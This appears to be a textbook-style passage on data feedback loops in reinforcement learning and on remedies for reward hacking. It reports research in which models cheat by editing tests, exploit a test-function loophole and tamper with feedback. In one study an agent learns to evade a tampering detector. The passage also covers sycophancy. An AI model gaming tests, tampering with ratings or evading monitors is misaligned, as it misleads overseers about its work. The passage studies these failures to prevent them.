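Liu and colleagues measure a record's influence by asking how training would have gone without it. One removes a record from one update, continues training, lets every later policy collect its own data anew, and compares the finished policy with the original. If f is some measure of the finished policy, such as its average reward, the influence of record z is

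$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

where θ are the final weights of the original run and $\theta_{-z}$ those of the run without z.

Retraining once for every record would take far too long, so their method, RL-IF, estimates the difference from a single run. Let Δ be the change in the weights that the removal causes. Right after the update that used the record,

$$\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$$

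where η is the learning rate, b is the number of records in the update and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on z. Later training carries this change forward. In each later round, let $\Delta_0$ be the change at the start of the round and $\Delta_j$ the change after j gradient steps. Then

$$\Delta_j = A_j\,\Delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\Delta_0$$

$$A_j = I - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla^2 \ell(x), \qquad B_j = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla \ell(x)\,\nabla \log P(x \mid \theta)^{\top}$$

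The sums run over the records x in that step. The term with A is the optimisation effect, which is how a gradient step shrinks or enlarges an existing difference when both runs use the same data. It depends on the curvature of the loss. The term with B is the sampling effect. The two runs began the round with different weights, so their policies collect different data, and B converts this difference in data into a further change in the weights. For the rest of the round in which z was collected, B is zero because the data have already been collected.

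Suppose a model has a single weight, each round has three gradient steps, A is 0.9 and B is 0.02. After one round, the optimisation effect alone leaves 72.9% of the original difference, and the two effects together leave 78.3%. The gap compounds, and after ten rounds the figures are 4.2% and 8.7%, so the sampling effect has roughly doubled the remaining difference.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimates on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The effect of one record was too small to measure reliably, so they removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each. They retrained 32 times without each subset, collecting later data afresh, and checked whether RL-IF had ranked the subsets correctly. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and the actual effects:

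| Estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, an older method that ignores later training | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Optimisation and sampling effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including the sampling effect made almost no difference. But correlations of about 0.2 are low, so the test shows only that the extra term did not improve a weak prediction. The test also covered just two rounds, so a removal could change at most one later batch of data. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the two estimates grows slowly over longer runs, but they assume a learning rate that falls steadily from round to round.

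On FrozenLake, a small game about crossing ice, the sampling effect did seem to matter. When single records were removed, the correlation was 0.687 with the sampling term and 0.461 without it. The second figure has a standard error of 0.16, so the difference is only suggestive. FrozenLake used a learning rate 50 times as high as Ant's, and its loss had far less curvature, so the same data could move the policy further.

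The estimates are already useful for choosing data. In a lunar-landing game, some records looked harmful over one round but improved the policy over several. Liu and colleagues built a filter that scores records by their effects up to five rounds ahead, drops the most harmful (usually a tenth of them) and retrains on the rest. It matched the performance of ordinary training with 43% fewer rollouts on average, though scoring and retraining added 62% to 128% to each round's computing time.

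### Why a passive learner still fails

The sampling effect seems too small to explain why the passive agents of Ostrovski and colleagues failed on data that had been enough for active ones. Variants of their "tandem" experiment rule out some simple explanations. More updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so the problem was not just too little training. Q-learning uses its own estimates of future reward as targets, which can amplify errors, but the passive agent still failed in most games when it used the active agent's targets instead. It did as well as the active agent when it shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network, which suggests that a flexible network generalises wrongly about moves that are rare in the data.

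The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when the share reached 50%.

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because the two experiments change different things. Removing a few records still lets the learner collect its own data in both runs, so it can correct any error the removal causes. The tandem experiment removes that ability for the whole of training. A learner can therefore depend heavily on collecting its own data but very little on any one record.

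A single record can still be decisive when behaviour changes abruptly. In the two-option example, the greedy learner is certain to end up with the worse option if its first try of A fails, but has only a 4/9 chance of doing so if that try succeeds. RL-IF assumes that a small change in the weights makes a small change in behaviour, so it would be unreliable for such a learner.

### Checks that a team can run

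Few teams can afford thousands of retraining runs. Five cheaper checks show where the data depend on the system's behaviour.

**A team can have the system choose a small share of its actions at random.** The current weights do not affect these choices, so the team can compare the resulting data with the rest. The coding assistant from an earlier section could pick between styles X and Y at random in 5% of cases. If programmers accept 50% of suggestions in style X and 60% in style Y, the gap reaches twice its standard error after about 200 random suggestions in each style. At a 5% rate, that takes about 8,000 suggestions in all. A language model that chose words at random would produce nonsense, so a team would randomise among plausible answers instead.

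**The system should log the probability of each action** when it takes the action, along with the model version and sampling settings, because the next update will change that probability. Importance weighting needs these probabilities, and they also provide a quick test of whether it will work. The test divides the new policy's probability for each logged action by the logged probability, then averages the results. With enough data, the average should be close to 1. If 60% of the new policy's actions could never appear in the log, the average will be about 0.4.

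A team can measure the effect of its updates by **keeping a frozen policy running**, so that some users continue to get an old version while the others get the updates. Suppose the share of difficult questions falls from 30% to 20% among users of the updated support bot, and from 30% to 28% among users of the frozen one. The updates then account for about 8 of the 10 points. This comparison doesn't capture the bot's whole effect, because the frozen version may be driving people away too. The team should keep each user on one version, since a user who switches carries the effects of one version into the data of the other.

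**Counting dropped records by type** can reveal a problem that the total hides. Suppose a fifth of an agent's tasks are hard, and 2% of its tool calls are broken on both hard and easy tasks. If the rate rises to 8% on hard tasks and falls to 0.5% on easy ones, the overall rate is still 2%. The team would see the change only if it counted broken calls separately for hard and easy tasks.

**Every example should have a record of where it came from.** The record should include the model that wrote the example, the instructions and memories in that model's context, and the filter that approved the example. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show how little contaminated data it takes to cause trouble. They gave models arithmetic puzzles as two program files, one with the puzzle and one with the test. A model could either solve the puzzle or edit the files so that any answer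 passed.

OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 solutions, of which the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. In about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated. A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. After supervised training on the filtered solutions and then reinforcement learning, it cheated on more than 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. If a team recorded where each training example came from, it could find every example that only the editable test had approved and recheck it another way.

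### Which link to cut

The checks also help to locate a problem, and a remedy is likelier to work if it acts at the same place. The loop has four links where a team can intervene:

| Link | Typical sign | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The random slice disagrees with the ordinary data | Keep trying the alternatives | Some worse choices |
| Feedback | Scores rise while an independent measure does not | Separate the action taken from the action rated | People must judge actions nobody took |
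| Retention | One type of dropped record becomes more common | Penalise it instead of dropping it | Honest attempts flagged by mistake lose reward too |
| Update | New versions drift from the frozen one in unwanted ways | Reference model, human data, tests before release | Slower learning and later releases |

### Collection: paying for exploration

In the two-option example, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. A learner that picks at random in 5% of rounds will still choose B in 2.5% of rounds after it has identified A as the better option. It therefore loses an average of 0.025 × 0.1, or 0.0025, a round. The greedy learner ends up with B two times in three, so its average long-run loss is 0.067 a round, about 27 times as much.

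Random choices make the early mistake temporary, though they do not prevent it. Once A's failures outnumber its successes by one, the learner needs an average of five more tries of A to even the count. It tries A once every 40 rounds, so it returns to A after about 200 rounds. A higher rate of random choices would bring it back sooner but make it choose the worse option more often afterwards, which is why many systems explore a lot at first and less later.

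Exploration can be unacceptable where a bad choice does serious harm, as in medicine. It is also inefficient when there are many options and only a few are good. And a random choice in a single round does not reveal slow effects. A news site that runs one careful story in a week of sensational ones will not learn how subscribers would respond to a year of careful reporting.

Other remedies for this link do not intervene in the learner's choices. LURE weights correct the proportions of the examples an active learner has picked, and context swapping passes the later benefits of an action to a different learner.

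### Feedback: rating an action other than the one taken

Exploration does not help if the system can corrupt the scores it receives. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy. In each situation, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other, called the query. The update uses only the query and its rating.

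Suppose an agent can either do its work or tamper with the display that shows it the supervisor's ratings. The supervisor rates work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating appears next. The agent does each half the time.

| Action | True rating | Average rating shown in ordinary training | Average rating shown with a separate query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

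In ordinary training, tampering raises its own rating, so the agent learns to tamper. With a separate query, the agent still tampers half the time at first, but tampering raises the rating of whichever action the supervisor is judging. The average ratings for work and tampering therefore both rise by 5, and the average for work remains higher by 1.

The general argument resembles the one for subtracting a baseline. If k is the query, δ(k) its true rating and c the amount that tampering adds, the average update is

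$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1. The split into two terms is valid because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k.

This protection works only if tampering affects every query equally. If tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, the average rating shown would be 5 for tampering and 1 for work, and the agent would learn to tamper. Uesato and colleagues think the requirement is too strict for many real settings. For example, an assistant that persuades its user to like flattery raises the rating of flattery in particular.

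They tested the method in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change its score by moving a block. In these results, "policy gradient" refers to the version of the method based on that algorithm:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
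| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before query and action were separated. An approval rating covers an action's long-term consequences, so the agent needs to maximise only the current rating and gains nothing by setting up later chances to tamper, though it still tampered when it came across a chance. Separating query from action reduced tampering to the level of an agent with secure feedback, which presumably disturbed the blocks only by accident. In a version based on Q-learning, the separation lowered tampering from 26% to 12%, still twice the level of the agent with secure feedback.

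The experiment had an unusually good supervisor, a network trained on the true rewards, and its agents took about 100 million steps. Human supervisors could give far fewer ratings and would have to judge actions whose results they never see. That is hard to arrange with live users, because a programmer can react to the edit Composer made, but not easily to one it might have made instead.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of approval for tasks with several steps. The method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set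 of thorough tests.

The overseer's forecast must not depend on how things turn out, or the incentive returns. MONA also does not stop a single action, such as a flattering answer, from earning an undeserved reward. It prevents a model from learning good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise, which is why Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems.

### Retention: penalising or dropping

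When a monitor flags a bad attempt, the team can drop it from training or keep it with a penalty. One danger of dropping it is that the model is not penalised for the failure, as happened with Composer's broken tool calls.

Researchers compared the two responses by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let a solution define its own version of the function that ran the tests. The model almost never did this before training, but after 200 updates without a safeguard it exploited the loophole 79% of the time. When a monitor recognised every exploit, penalising the flagged attempts kept the rate at about 0%, and dropping them kept it at 0.9%. Both of the resulting models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

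Dropping was less effective because some correct solutions also replaced the test function. The monitor did not count these as exploits, so they earned the full reward, and replacing the function became more common.

With less accurate monitors, exploits rose above 20% in four of the runs that dropped flagged attempts, but in only one that penalised them. At the same monitor accuracy, however, the models trained by dropping flagged attempts solved slightly more problems, probably because penalties on wrongly flagged attempts discouraged honest work. Each set-up had only three runs, and results varied a good deal between them.

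Simple arithmetic shows when a penalty is large enough. Say a successful exploit earns 1, the monitor catches a share q of exploits, and each one caught loses p. The average reward of an exploit is then

$$1 - qp$$

Training makes exploits less common only if their average reward, after penalties, is below the policy's average reward. If an exploit earns 1 before any penalty, the policy's average is 0.2 and the penalty is 1, the monitor must catch more than 80% of exploits. Doubling the penalty lowers this threshold to 40%, but it also takes twice as much reward from correct answers that the monitor flags by mistake. If flagged answers are dropped instead and this removes half of a batch, any exploit the monitor misses counts for twice as much in the update.

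Filtering works better on data the learner did not write, because the learner cannot respond by producing more of what the filter drops. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions before supervised training, cheating stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. Penalties during reinforcement learning brought cheating below 20% and let honest solutions keep improving. A strict instruction not to edit the tests also reduced cheating, but honest solutions fell to zero.

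The two successful remedies need different information. Filtering requires knowing which solutions are really correct, but only once, for a fixed set of examples. The penalty requires checking every new rollout, but here the check only had to detect whether the model had edited a file, which a program can do by comparing the file with the original.

Even a perfect filter on final answers can miss harmful patterns in the reasoning behind them. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass a set of tests even if this meant writing special cases for incorrect ones. They kept only the honest solutions, then trained the model on them without that instruction. After training, the model cheated more than before. About half of the honest solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and a third stated an intention to pass them, so the model had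 apparently learned to think about the tests. Cheating fell when the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts. They consider the set-up too unusual to explain cheating by leading models.

A penalty also trains the model against the monitor. Uesato and colleagues built a detector that caught all tampering by a previously unseen agent. When they used it to penalise an agent during training, the agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

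One response is to keep changing the penalties. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model read rollouts at intervals during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then applies the penalties. In counselling and creative writing, training with the reward model alone kept raising the reward score, but results on outside tests eventually declined. With the changing penalties, training could continue longer and produced better results. The method needs a judge to check every rollout, and it can penalise only habits that the language model identifies as bad.

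For an agent with a memory, retention means what it stores. If the agent discards written rules after each task, a wrong rule cannot directly guide later work.

### Update: limiting how far the model moves

The remaining remedies accept the data and limit what the data do to the model. A common one subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

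$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where β sets the strength of the pull. For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model takes some action 1% of the time, and it earns 1 more than every alternative. With β at 0.5, training raises it to about 7%. With β at 0.1, it reaches 99.6%.

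The formula doesn't distinguish exploits from good solutions, so a pull strong enough to hold back a rare exploit also holds back a rare good solution. The pull also doesn't correct habits that the reference model already has, like the goblins that reached GPT-5.5 through its training examples. It weakens if the team keeps replacing the reference with the latest model. With β at 0.5, the probability of the action above would rise from 7% to 36% after one replacement and to 80% after two.

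Keeping a fixed share of human-written data in every training set also holds a model in place, if the share is large enough. In the earlier example, answers that mention goblins are 10% more likely to enter the next training set, and goblins start in one answer in 1,000. If x is their current frequency, $x_0$ the frequency in human text and h the human share, then while goblins are rare

$$x_{\text{next}} \approx h\,x_0 + (1-h)\times 1.1\,x$$

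| Human share of each training set | Where the frequency of goblins settles |
|---|---|
| 5% | It keeps growing |
| 10% | About 10 in 1,000 |
| 20% | About 1.7 in 1,000 |

The share has to exceed about 9% to stop the growth, and stronger selection would require a larger share. Human data cost money to collect and check, and a fixed collection gradually goes out of date. Recent text attributed to people may also contain model output, which is another reason to record where examples came from.

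The last safeguard is to evaluate each version before release. Cursor does this in every five-hour cycle. Evaluation catches only the problems that the tests measure, and OpenAI's tests before the sycophantic GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy. Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss slow drift, so it helps to compare it with the frozen policy too.

A detector can be more useful for deciding whether to deploy a model than as part of the reward. Uesato and colleagues point out that a team can decline to deploy any model that a detector catches tampering. This works only if the model has not learned to evade the detector, so the team should keep at least one detector out of training. Repeated attempts also weaken the safeguard. If a test misses 10% of bad versions and a team submits ten of them in turn, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass.
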